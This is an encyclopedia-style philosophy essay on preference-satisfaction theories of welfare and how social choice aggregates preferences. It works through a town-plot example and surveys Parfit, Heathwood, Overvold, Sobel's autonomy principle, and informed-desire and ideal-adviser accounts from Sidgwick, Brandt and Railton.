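# Preference-Based Welfare and the Question of Whose Preferences a Social Choice Should Count

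## Preferences, welfare and social choice

According to preference-based theories of welfare in moral philosophy and economics, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, or what she would want after reflection. Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn the preferences of many individuals into one ranking or decision. Both subjects are relevant when somebody has to decide for a group. If each member's life goes better when she gets what she wants, then a legislature or a hospital board might try to find out what the members want and choose whatever gives them the most of it. This is hard to do because people base some wants on false beliefs, want good or bad things to happen to their neighbours, and sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have. Some critics object to adding up different people's wants at all.

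Welfare here means how well a life goes for the person who lives it, as do "well-being" and "a person's good". This is different from moral goodness and from benefit to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and good for those who receive it, though it remains an open question whether giving it was good for the giver.

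### Desires, preferences and utility

To desire a state of affairs is to want it to hold, while to prefer it is to want it more than some alternative. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain why theorists of welfare have tended to move from desires to preferences. Suppose a woman badly wants a good job and mildly wants a new bicycle. If her welfare depended on the number or percentage of her desires that were satisfied, she would be equally well off with only the job or only the bicycle. But she prefers the job without the bicycle to the bicycle without the job, so a preference-based account correctly implies that she is better off with the job.

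Satisfying a desire differs from feeling satisfied. On the standard account, which Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), a desire is satisfied if the desired state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person knows about it or feels anything. If a mother wants her son to get home through a storm, her desire is satisfied when he arrives, even if his phone is dead and she lies awake until morning. Conversely, a man who wants an honest business partner may feel content with a dishonest one who hides it well, but his desire is unsatisfied. Not every defender of the approach favors this account, and Heathwood's own *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) develops a version on which welfare consists in believing that one is getting what one wants.

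A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a higher number marks a more preferred option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and explained preferences by saying that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure that quantity, and that social scientists should keep to comparisons of more and less. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility became a numerical record of it.

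The least demanding way to represent a person's preferences is with an ordinal utility function *u*, where *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. If someone would rather spend a free day walking than reading, and reading than cleaning, the three options could be assigned the numbers 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would work just as well, because only their order matters. Even an ordinal function requires the person's preferences to be complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if she ranks walking at least as high as reading, and reading at least as high as cleaning, she ranks walking at least as high as cleaning.

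A cardinal utility function also shows how much more she prefers one option to another. It is usually constructed from gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. We assign 1 to walking and 0 to cleaning, then find the probability at which she is indifferent between reading for certain and a lottery that yields either walking or cleaning. If she is indifferent when the chance of walking is 0.8, the lottery is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so reading also gets 0.8. The gap between reading and cleaning is then four times the gap between walking and reading, and this ratio measures how much more strongly she holds the first preference than the second.

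The starting numbers 1 and 0 were arbitrary, like the fixed points on the Celsius scale. Multiplying every number by the same positive amount, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change how the gaps compare. The method therefore works for only one person at a time. If her brother goes through the same exercise, the results don't show whether a gap of 0.8 for him is larger or smaller than a gap of 0.8 for her. Greaves and Lederman note that Amartya Sen and John Weymark have both contested the further step of treating gaps that come from gambles as gaps in welfare.

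### Why welfare might consist in getting what one wants

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that welfare consists in the satisfaction of a person's preferences or desires. A thought experiment by Robert Nozick shows how hedonism and the preference-satisfaction theory differ. He imagines a machine that could give someone the lifelong experience of writing a great novel while she lay connected to it and wrote nothing. Her life may be going very well if only experience matters, but if she wanted to write a great novel, she has not got what she wanted. Critics commonly object that objective-list theories are élitist,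 since the theorist seems to be telling people that things they neither enjoy nor want are good for them.

One reason for the preference-satisfaction theory is that it defers to the person's own view. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, called this preference autonomy and wrote that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Peter Railton made the more cautious claim that what is good for a person must connect with something she would find compelling or attractive to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware. Heathwood suspects that this seems right to many people, because it is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. The same thought counts against hedonism. If a woman has the friendship, privacy and achievement she wanted, and judges her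 life a good one, it seems arrogant to insist that it contains too little pleasure to be good.

The argument from deference can also be used against the preference theory. People normally want to write a great novel because they think it is worthwhile, and they don't think its worth comes from satisfying their desire. Aristotle made this point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being treats it as a difficulty for the whole approach. If Aristotle was right, a person's wants may still be the best available evidence of what benefits her, and there may be excellent reasons not to overrule her. But the theory needs the stronger claim that her wanting a thing is what makes it good, and that claim would be false.

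The other reason is practical. Pleasure is hard to observe and harder to compare between people, whereas anyone can observe choices. The economist A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He wanted to relate those states to a measure in money, and saw that he could do so only through desires and aversions, which show in what people will pay. Later welfare economists kept the measure but treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself rather than as a sign of it.

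How much choices reveal is less clear than this history suggests. A choice reflects beliefs as well as preferences, so a student who picks a university is acting on guesses about where it will lead. People also have preferences between things they cannot choose between, as when someone who is ill would prefer to be well. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in the thin sense of being disposed to go after it from being genuinely attracted to it. Only the thin sense is easy to infer from behaviour, and it is the less plausible guide to how well a life is going.

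The two reasons are also in tension. People choose partly out of concern for others, loyalty to a tradition or a sense of justice, so a notion of preference wide enough to explain all their choices is too wide to capture their welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences traces this problem to Sen. If the notion is narrowed to fit welfare, choices no longer measure preferences directly. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, add a more basic doubt. "Whatever is most valuable" is a sensible answer to the question of what to choose, but "whatever I would choose" is hardly an answer to the question of what is most valuable.

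### From one person's welfare to a decision for many

A theory of welfare does not settle what anyone ought to do. Somebody could accept the preference-satisfaction theory and still think that rights or fairness limit the pursuit of welfare. Utilitarianism is the best-known way to get from welfare to action, and Sen and Williams analyse it as a combination of three claims. Welfarism is the claim that the value of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare of the people in it. Sum-ranking is the claim that one should assess their welfare by adding it up. Consequentialism is the claim that one should choose actions, rules and institutions by the value of the states of affairs they lead to. Preference utilitarianism is the version that adds up preference satisfaction across everyone affected.

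The claims are separable. A person could accept welfarism and consequentialism but reject sum-ranking, and instead judge each outcome by the welfare of whoever is worst off in it. Sen and Williams mention that economists have often read John Rawls's difference principle this way.

Separating the claims also shows what information a utilitarian sets aside at each step. Welfarism reduces the information about a society of *n* people to *n* numbers, one for each person's welfare. Sum-ranking adds these numbers into a total, which discards their distribution and the identity of those who gain and lose. Dividing the total by the number of people, as average utilitarians do, does not restore this information. Consequentialism extends these limits from the assessment of outcomes to the assessment of acts, so who did what to whom makes no difference in itself. Sen and Williams think this is an impoverished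 picture of persons, and compare it to the place of petrol tanks in an analysis of national fuel consumption. Yet they grant that utilitarianism's appeal comes from the ordinary thought that it must be sensible to bring about what people want.

They also point out that a criterion of public choice presupposes a public agent, a body that applies it to choose states of affairs for the whole society. Whether a society should have a single decision-making body of this kind is itself a political question.

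Even where such a body exists, it must make three decisions before it can combine people's views. Baum (2020) describes them in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* as part of designing AI systems, but observes that they arise in every social choice. The first, standing, is who belongs to the group whose views count; most electorates leave out children, for example. The second, measurement, is how to find out each member's views. The third, aggregation, is how to combine those views into one for the group.

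Choosing how to measure preferences is not just a technical matter, because votes, purchases, surveys and observed behaviour often give different results for the same person. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. She favours saving energy when asked how she should drive, but on the road she seems to favour speed. Either could be taken as her true view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses against present ones. The discount rates in those studies ranged from −6 per cent, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing. Some of the spread came from differences in what people were valuing, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to the researchers' procedures.

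How a social choice combines preferences matters as much as whose preferences it counts. In a United States presidential election, a candidate can win the most votes nationally and still lose, because the system first groups votes by state.

A group may vote on its own rules, including the rule about who votes, but somebody must first settle who takes part in that vote and how to count it. Women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. For this reason Baum insists that the three decisions come at the outset and cannot be left to the process itself. A preference utilitarian answers all three, at least in outline, by giving standing to everyone affected, measuring the strength of their preferences, and adding them up.

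A small case illustrates that answer. A town has a vacant plot that it will turn into either a garden or a workshop. Ann wants the garden very much. Ben and Cal each want the workshop, but somewhat less strongly. Dee would use neither, but she wants Ann to get her way. In the table, each resident's favoured option gets points for how strongly they prefer it, and the other option gets zero.

| Resident | What the resident wants | Garden | Workshop |
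|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | The garden | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | The workshop | 0 | 6 |
| Cal | The workshop | 0 | 6 |
| Dee | That Ann should have her way | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 12 |

The points are assumed to be cardinal and to lie on a common scale, so that one point for Ann stands for as much as one point for Ben. As Greaves and Lederman stress, the preference-satisfaction theorist starts with a separate ranking for each person, and nothing obvious in those rankings links one person's to another's.

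Given the assumption, the garden yields (10, 0, 0, 4) and the workshop (0, 6, 6, 0), in the order Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee. A welfarist looks only at these lists, so Dee's 4 counts in the same way as anyone else's number. Sum-ranking compares their totals and ranks the garden's outcome higher, by 14 to 12. A consequentialist concludes that the town should therefore choose the garden. Later questions about what to count will change this result.

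## Which of a person's desires bear on her own good

Dee's 4 points decided the case of the vacant plot, though she only wanted Ann to get her way. If we add those points to a sum of welfare, we assume that Dee's own life goes better if Ann gets the garden, even if Dee moves away and never hears what the town built. Many philosophers who think welfare depends on desire would reject that assumption.

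The best-known case against counting every desire comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. A man meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without the man finding out. An unrestricted theory, on which the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils all his desires, implies that the recovery made the man's life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

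Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the man in the earlier example whose business partner is secretly dishonest seems worse off even if he never finds out. A desire theorist who agrees needs another difference between the two desires, and an obvious candidate is that only the wish for an honest partner concerns the life of the person who has it. *Hidden Desires* (2022) calls desires like the wish for the stranger's recovery "remote" because their objects seem too unrelated to a person's life to affect how well it goes.

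### The problem of self-sacrifice

Another difficulty arises when people knowingly choose to help others at their own expense. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that self-sacrifice is logically impossible on accounts that identify a person's self-interest with what she would most want to do, all things considered, if she had complete information. An act is self-sacrifice only if the agent performs it voluntarily, foresees the loss, and could have done something better for herself. But an agent who acts voluntarily does what she most wants, at least in a broad sense of "want" that covers every motive, including duty. If she is also fully informed, these accounts imply that what she most wants is best for her, so no alternative could have been better for her.

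Overvold's example is a father who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college, and whose only real asset is a life insurance policy. He ends his life so that they can collect the money. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, agrees that this is plainly a sacrifice, but argues that a desire theorist can say so without excluding any desires. On this account, the theorist should rank whole lives by all the desires the father would have during each life, subtracting the frustrated ones from the satisfied ones and weighting each by its strength, and not by what he prefers at the moment of choice.

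Suppose the early death satisfies the father's wish about college, worth 50, and little else. If he lives, that wish is frustrated, which counts as −50, but over the following decades he forms and satisfies other desires worth 300. The longer life is then better for him, at 250 compared with 50, although he prefers the shorter one. Self-sacrifice is possible because people can know what they will want later without being moved by it now.

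This reply applies less clearly to a sacrifice that involves no future loss. Heathwood imagines Alice, who badly wants to go dancing but spends the evening at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. Since she stays by choice, staying seems to be what she most wants all evening. Heathwood replies that how good the disco would have been for her depends on the desires she would have had there, such as wanting to hear the song that was playing, and these might have been strong. If she would have spent the night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he doubts that she gave anything up.

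This way of counting allows for self-sacrifice, but it doesn't resolve Parfit's case of the stranger, since the satisfied wish still adds to the total of the man who had it. It also faces a separate objection from Parfit, who describes an addictive drug that creates strong desires and then satisfies them.

### Desires about oneself

Most desire theorists have responded to these problems by excluding some desires. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, considered only what a man desires for himself and "not benevolently for others". Later writers have tried to specify more exactly which desires to exclude.

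Parfit's Success Theory counts only a person's desires about his own life. It excludes the wish for the stranger's recovery but includes the wish not to be deceived. Someone might try to get around this restriction by saying that he wants to live a life in which all his desires come true, whatever they are about. Parfit answers that this isn't really a desire about the person's own life. He compares it to saying that a man who cuts his cheek while shaving changes Confucius. It becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

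Parfit then imagines an exile who cannot communicate with his children and wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them and he never hears of it, Success Theory implies this isn't bad for him. Suppose instead that he worked hard to give his children a good start, and their lives go badly partly because of his mistakes in raising them. One of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent, and he has failed, so his own life has gone worse. Parfit thinks this holds even if the children's troubles begin after he dies, because his death only ensures that he will never know.

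The loss of a child seems to matter to a parent's good even if the parent was not at fault. Heathwood makes a similar complaint with a happier case. If what a fan wants most is for her team to win tonight, and it wins, then something has gone well for her, though her desire wasn't about her. She cannot make it about herself by saying that she wants to live the life of someone whose team wins, because Parfit does not let the exile redescribe his wish for his children in that way.

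Under Overvold's more exact test, a person's desire for an outcome at a certain time counts only if the outcome could not occur unless she existed then. Her desire to eat a good meal passes, but her desire for a stranger's recovery fails. Because some of her informed desires no longer count towards her self-interest, she can knowingly act against it, which makes self-sacrifice possible again.

Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, describes how Overvold handled a woman's desire for her spouse to be happy. Nobody can be her spouse unless she exists, so this desire seems to pass Overvold's test. He therefore added that she must want the outcome because of her own essential involvement in it. Thomas Carson suggested subtracting the part of the desire that purely concerns the other person. Suppose her desire for her husband's happiness has strength 10 if she will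 be there to share it, but would have strength 7 if she were never to see him again. Under this proposal, only the difference of 3 bears on her own good.

Sobel argues that even with this addition, the test counts the wrong desires. A person's desire to keep her promise passes because she must exist to keep it, but people usually regard promise-keeping as a constraint on pursuing their interests. The test also excludes the wish that one's estate be well managed after one's death, which might seem relevant to how one's life went. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, likewise found it counterintuitive that the person must be alive when her desire is satisfied. The two restrictions give different results in Parfit's case of the dead parent.

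### Desires held with real attraction

Heathwood's 2019 proposal places no limit on what a desire can be for, but counts only desires that involve genuine attraction. He tests this on two friends who both crave the last slice of pizza. One says she couldn't eat another thing and lets the other have it. She craves it all evening but never wishes she had chosen differently. In the behavioural sense of wanting, she got what she most wanted. But of the two outcomes, only eating the slice herself appealed to her, so Heathwood can say she acted against her own interest.

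The restriction also explains some cases that do not involve altruism. A smoker resists intense cravings for a month and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. At every moment he was most disposed to abstain, and he did, yet he would have called it a terrible month. The sports fan poses no difficulty, since she is plainly attracted to her team's victory. Heathwood's own hard case is a being that pursues goals without any enthusiasm and wins a game of chess. He thinks that winning does not benefit this being, because nothing could benefit a being to whom nothing appeals, and that we are tempted to say otherwise only because we imagine someone who would mind losing.

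Heathwood accepts that altruism can be in a person's own interest. If the woman had been delighted to see her friend eat the slice, and would have felt guilty eating it herself, giving it away may have been best for her. The same generous choice may therefore benefit one person and not another, depending on how warmly each feels about it. Sobel doubts that warmth of feeling separates the desires that bear on a person's good from those that don't. He is discussing a similar distinction of Sen's, between sympathy, where another's pain hurts us, and commitment, where we think it wrong and are ready to act. Sobel observes that being pained by someone else's pain is often already a moral response.

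Attraction does not explain why the stranger's recovery seems not to benefit the man in Parfit's case either, since he wanted it out of real sympathy. For such cases Heathwood relies on the belief requirement in his 2006 version of the theory, which is not met here because the man never came to believe that the stranger had recovered. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (2023) also responds to Parfit's example by requiring awareness.

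If a person must know that a desire has been satisfied to benefit from it, the desire theory loses one of its main attractions. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas 2010) repeats Joel Feinberg's case of Judy, who spends thirty years building an institution. A month before her death it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide this from her. Her life seems to have gone worse as a result, yet under this requirement it is hard to see why a frustrated desire she never hears of should harm her.

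Lukas prefers to keep the unrestricted theory and accept what it implies about the stranger. On his version, every satisfied desire is good for the person in proportion to its intensity, every frustrated desire is bad for her in the same proportion, and the value of her life is the sum. He makes the result easier to accept by holding that the combination of the man's wanting the cure and its taking place is good for him, not the cure by itself. Lukas also accepts that if he wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, its being prime is good for him. He argues that the theory covers Judy's case precisely because it allows desires to range so widely over the world.

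Lukas's position is easier to accept when we assess one person's welfare than when we add up the welfare of many. In the total, people's strong wishes about a stranger's affairs could outweigh the stranger's own wants, because satisfying those wishes would count as good for the people who have them.

### Sobel's dilemma

Even a perfect restriction might not identify what a social choice should promote. Sobel presents a dilemma for anyone who holds both that welfare depends on preferences and that morality consists in promoting total welfare. His argument can be set out in steps:

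1. A preference account of welfare either counts all of a person's informed, all-things-considered preferences, which Sobel calls an inclusive account, or leaves some of them out.
2. On an inclusive account, whatever she prefers overall is better for her, so she cannot knowingly choose what is worse for her.
3. Promoting total welfare often requires people to make such choices, so on an inclusive account they could not be motivated to do as morality requires unless it was also best for them.
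4. An inclusive account also treats an altruist's concern for others as her own interest, so a procedure that promotes her welfare gives her less.
5. If the account leaves some preferences out, part of what matters to a person is not part of her welfare.
6. A main reason for promoting people's welfare was that it seemed to include everything that mattered to them.
7. On either account, then, welfare is a poor choice for what morality should promote.

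Sobel illustrates the fourth step with an example from Allan Gibbard. Iago and Desdemona have to divide a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if it would otherwise go to waste, but she wants an even split because it is fair. A compromise halfway between their first choices gives Iago three quarters and Desdemona one quarter.

If Desdemona accepts this method as the correct morality and wants what it recommends, her new first choice is one quarter, and the next compromise gives her an eighth. After *n* rounds she gets (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ of the cake, which approaches zero. Any compromise strictly between their first choices, halfway or not, gives Iago more than half, because Desdemona is fair and wants no more than half for herself.

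Heathwood's way of counting desires solves part of the problem. He includes every desire but doesn't assume that the option a person prefers is best for her, so he can reject the second step. The penalty for altruism is harder to avoid. Desdemona's appetite would count in favour of giving her more cake, but her wish for a fair division would still count against giving her more than half. Iago has no such wish, so his desires would not count against giving him more than half.

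On the other side of the dilemma, a theorist has to decide which preferences to exclude. Sobel argues that excluding moral preferences isn't enough, because many other concerns aren't self-interested either. People want their country or their department to do well beyond any benefit to themselves, and someone might even want to maximise the welfare of everyone called David. Moral preferences might be excluded because adding up everyone's welfare already expresses moral concern, but the sum doesn't express some moral convictions, such as the belief that it is wrong to kill one person to save several. Someone who holds that belief doesn't regard it as a private interest either.

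Any theory that excludes some preferences from a person's welfare may exclude ones that matter greatly to her. Someone might prefer saving 10,000 acres of rainforest to an important boost to her career. If her concern for the forest is not part of her welfare, taking her into account through her welfare gives no direct reason to save it. Sobel compares this to a waiter who hears a customer order salad, asks what she would want if she ignored her health, and brings her ice cream. She did want ice cream in that sense, but she never agreed to let that preference decide her meal.

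### The autonomy principle

Sobel proposes that each informed person should decide which of her concerns receive the weight she is due, knowing how the procedure will combine them with other people's. He calls this the autonomy principle. It does not let her decide how much weight she has.

The principle depends on a distinction between preferring an outcome and preferring something as input to the decision. When friends choose a film, "I'd like us to see this one" can mean that it is the film they ought to see, all things considered, or it can mean "count me in favour of this one, and let's see whatever wins". Desdemona's request for half the cake was a preference about the outcome. If she understood that the procedure would balance her claims against Iago's, she could ask for the whole cake, and the halfway compromise would give each of them half. She would still be honest, because she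 would be stating her preference as input to the procedure.

A person may want to achieve something without anyone's help, and so give it no weight in the collective decision, even though success would make her life go better. The principle is therefore not a theory of welfare. It gives up welfarism but keeps the idea that a procedure should add up something on behalf of each person.

People could exploit the principle by misreporting what they care about. Someone who wants only half the cake might ask for all of it as a bargaining tactic. Sobel suggests letting people withhold weight from any of their concerns, but not give weight to things they don't care about for their own sake. This excludes false claims in theory, though a procedure would still need a way to detect them.

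Sen raises a more serious problem. Even if an idealist is ready to sacrifice her own welfare completely for a cause, it doesn't follow that others may ignore her welfare as long as they leave the cause unharmed. Sobel calls this a powerful objection, since the autonomy principle seems to permit people to harm her if she has put all her weight behind the cause. He responds that others may be obliged to consider her basic needs whatever she decides, while the principle governs everything else. On this view, if she puts all her weight behind the rainforest, others may disregard her love of great coffee but not her need for food.

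This amendment deals with Sen's case but may expose Sobel to his own objection to welfarism. He objected that welfare-promoting consequentialism would require a woman alone on a desert island to do what is best for her, even if she cares more about something else and nobody else is affected. If basic needs always count, she might have to put her own needs before what she cares about most. Sobel could say that only other people are obliged to meet her needs. But he warned welfarists that treating duties to oneself differently from duties to others threatens their consequentialism, and that warning would apply to him too.

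### Removing Dee's points

The proposals differ on whether to count Dee's wish for Ann to have her way. Success Theory excludes it because it isn't about Dee's own life. Overvold's test also excludes it, because Ann could get the garden even if Dee didn't exist. On Heathwood's 2019 proposal, it counts if Dee is really keen on the idea, but not if she merely thinks she ought to support Ann. Lukas would keep all 4 points.

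If Dee's wish is not part of her own good, her 4 points drop out of the sum of welfare. The garden then has only Ann's 10 points, and the workshop has 6 each from Ben and Cal, so the workshop wins 12 to 10.

The autonomy principle may restore the original result. If Dee knows how the procedure works and still wants her weight to go to Ann's garden, the garden wins by 14 to 12. But if she only wanted to make sure somebody considered Ann's wishes, she may withdraw her support once she learns that Ann's 10 points are already in the total. Neither answer depends on whether it is fair for Dee to add to Ann's side, which is Ronald Dworkin's concern when he objects to counting preferences about what other people get.

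## What a person would want after reflection

Without Dee's wish, the workshop wins the vacant plot by 12 points to 10. Six of those 12 points come from Cal, who mistakenly believes the workshop will have a lathe for turning table legs. If he knew that the plans don't include one, he would still prefer the workshop to the garden, but only slightly. Many philosophers who connect welfare with preference think the preference that matters is the one Cal would have if he knew the facts. They disagree about how much he would have to know, and about why a theory based on people's wants should count wants they don't yet have.

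### Why actual preferences mislead

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two examples of actual desires that are poor guides to a person's good. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage will fail, so getting what she wants won't benefit her. Another person has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to eat it, though he would love it if he tried it. He has no false beliefs about pineapple, but he doesn't know what it is like, and a list of facts wouldn't tell him. Haste can mislead even people who know the facts, as when someone resigns in a temper from a job she would want to keep if she slept on it.

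Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind the move to informed preferences. One is that a person's good must be connected with what motivates her. The other is that the motivations she would have if she understood the facts are better than those she has when she doesn't. John Stuart Mill had already combined the two in his test of competent judges. Under this test, one thing contributes more to a person's good than another if she would prefer it when fully acquainted with both. Sobel describes the informed-preference approach as dominant among philosophers who base welfare on preference. Its defenders include Harsanyi, who also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences.

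### Full foresight and cognitive psychotherapy

Henry Sidgwick formulated the best-known early version. In a passage quoted by Sobel (1997), he says that a man's good on the whole is what he would now desire if he could accurately foresee where every course of action open to him would lead and adequately imagine the results. The man has to know about all his options because a job that looks attractive by itself may look dull beside another. He also has to imagine them well, since he can know that a night shift ends at six without being able to imagine how he will feel at five. His good depends on what he would desire now, given this foresight, rather than on what he will desire later.

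Sidgwick pointed out that this definition mentions only facts, actual or hypothetical, and makes no judgement of value. In principle, a psychologist could discover someone's good without first deciding what is worth wanting. But Sidgwick wasn't satisfied with the definition, and added that a person's calm desire for his own good has authority, and that he rationally ought to follow it when it conflicts with another desire.

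Shaver thinks the problem was weakness of will. A man could foresee everything and still give in to temptation, and what he gave in to would not be his good. Sobel replies that the test concerns what the informed man prefers, and a weak-willed man is someone who prefers one thing and does another. This reply fails only if choices determine preferences, a view Sobel calls unpopular. He grants that a person's most intense desire may differ from his calm and stable one, and suggests that the theory could count only informed desires that last.

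Richard Brandt turned the test into a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt took from real therapies only the part that confronts a patient with facts and logic. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Nobody may use prestige, evaluative language, rewards or artificial relaxation to influence him, because any of these could bring in someone else's values. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational otherwise. He proposed that philosophers replace the word "good" with "rationally desired".

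In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who has a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. Learning the facts might remove the professor's reluctance if it came from a picture of the city that he got from films, but probably not if he simply loves snow.

Some desires survive any amount of information. Sennett mentions a man who eats compulsively though he fully understands the danger, and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and job. Their desires are rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted this consequence, writing that some desires resist change because people learned them so firmly at an early age. He could add that the compulsive eater's desire to be healthy also survives, and may outweigh his desire to eat. But that comparison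 would depend on the strength of each desire, and a compulsion is abnormally strong.

Sennett suggests a division that may be more natural. Desires that the facts would change are irrational, desires that the facts would create or strengthen are rational, and desires that the facts leave untouched are neither. Under this division, Brandt's procedure couldn't certify as rational a compulsion, a modest ambition that someone formed because she never had much choice, or even an ordinary liking for snow.

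The procedure might also destroy desires that seem harmless. Someone who pictured her own digestion vividly and often enough might lose her pleasure in food, but this would hardly show that good meals had never benefited her. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only if repeated exposure would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that "would" still refers to a hypothetical case, so Brandt has not distinguished what actually happens from what might happen. Her objection seems too strict, because we can have good evidence about what would happen in cases that never arise. But Brandt's answer doesn't exempt the diner's desire, because her pleasure in food really would fade.

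### Railton's ideal adviser

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) shows how the test became more demanding as theorists dealt with counterexamples. A man may want a strong drug because he doesn't know its long-term effects, so the theorist asks what he would want if he did. He may also need to know about the alternatives and be clever enough to understand what he learns. Even a choice between two films depends on how each would affect him, which he can't fully know until he has seen both. The theorist therefore requires him to have experienced every life open to him, and to reason correctly from his ends to the means.

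Once informed, a person may have little in common with their actual self. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. The informed self would like to work on a difficult problem, but that preference has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer.

Peter Railton's solution is to treat the informed self as an adviser. A person's good is what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. If a labourer's informed self is a mathematician, the mathematician knows that the labourer can't follow the proof, and may want the labourer to want a better-paid job or an evening class. Rosati (1995) uses the name "Ideal Advisor" for the family of full-information views that runs from Sidgwick through John Rawls and Brandt to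 Railton.

Shemmer objects that Railton hasn't explained how the adviser gets from his own desires to his advice. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, it doesn't follow that cleaning is good for the neighbour. An informed self who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might only have a perverse wish to see that self suffer. Railton needs the adviser to have good will, which means wanting to promote the actual self's welfare, but welfare is what the theory was meant to define.

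Alternatively, the adviser could pass on his own desires, except those for things the actual person wouldn't enjoy. For example, an adviser with a trained palate wants expensive wine but knows that his actual self would enjoy it too little to justify the price. Shemmer replies that this again relies on ideas the theory was supposed to explain, and that pleasure is now one of them.

Shemmer tries to repair the theory by requiring advice that the adviser has good reason to give and that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. Suppose the informed self has undergone a religious conversion, which the facts permitted but did not require. He now wants his actual self to convert too, but converting would be unreasonable from the actual self's standpoint, so the repaired theory excludes this advice. Shemmer concludes, however, that the remaining advice doesn't match what people ordinarily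 regard as part of their good, so we must give up either the theory or those intuitions.

### Whether one adviser could compare every life

Railton's adviser has to know what each possible life would be like. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. An adviser who has not lived a life may lack information that only experience provides. But if he lives all the lives one after another and remembers them, the earlier lives will change how he experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has been kissed many times cannot find out what it would be like to be kissed for the first time. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in an online post, *Against utilitarianism*, because a proposal for AI called coherent extrapolated volition relies on similar idealised selves.

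The adviser could instead forget each life before he begins the next, and recover all the memories at the end. He would then have experienced each life properly, but he would have reached his verdicts from different points of view and would have no obvious way to decide which verdict represents his own view.

Rosati's version of the objection concerns personality. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, explains it by comparing two choices. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream will have the same tastes afterwards whichever she eats. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change her personality to suit each, and might have no settled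 character on which to base a preference.

Velleman raises a related problem about how the adviser receives his information. Words, figures and pictures can convey the same fact but affect what people want in different ways. A patient may want an operation after reading its survival rate but not after watching a film of one, though both are accurate. Brandt asks for ideally vivid representation, but that doesn't determine which aspects of a fact to emphasize. If the patient's informed preference depends on that choice, the facts alone don't determine what he would want.

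One reply is that the adviser needn't be perfect. Gwern argues that any moral theory would fail if it had to give the right answer in every conceivable case, and that once we allow mistakes, an adviser with incomplete information is good enough. He cites a thesis in which Stephen Campbell similarly argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being exact. This is a good reply if the adviser's preferences are only evidence of a person's good, but it is less useful to someone who thinks those preferences determine that good. They can say that an imperfect adviser approximates what a perfect one would want, but if no perfect adviser is possible, there is nothing to approximate.

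A reader of Gwern's post suggests that when a person's informed selves disagree about which of two lives to recommend, the lives are incomparable. This seems acceptable in a theory of welfare, since people often find that neither of two careers would clearly be better for them. Anton Tupa, whose thesis Gwern also discusses, denies that an adviser has to adopt the point of view of someone living a life to judge it, because he doubts that knowing what something is like involves any evaluation.

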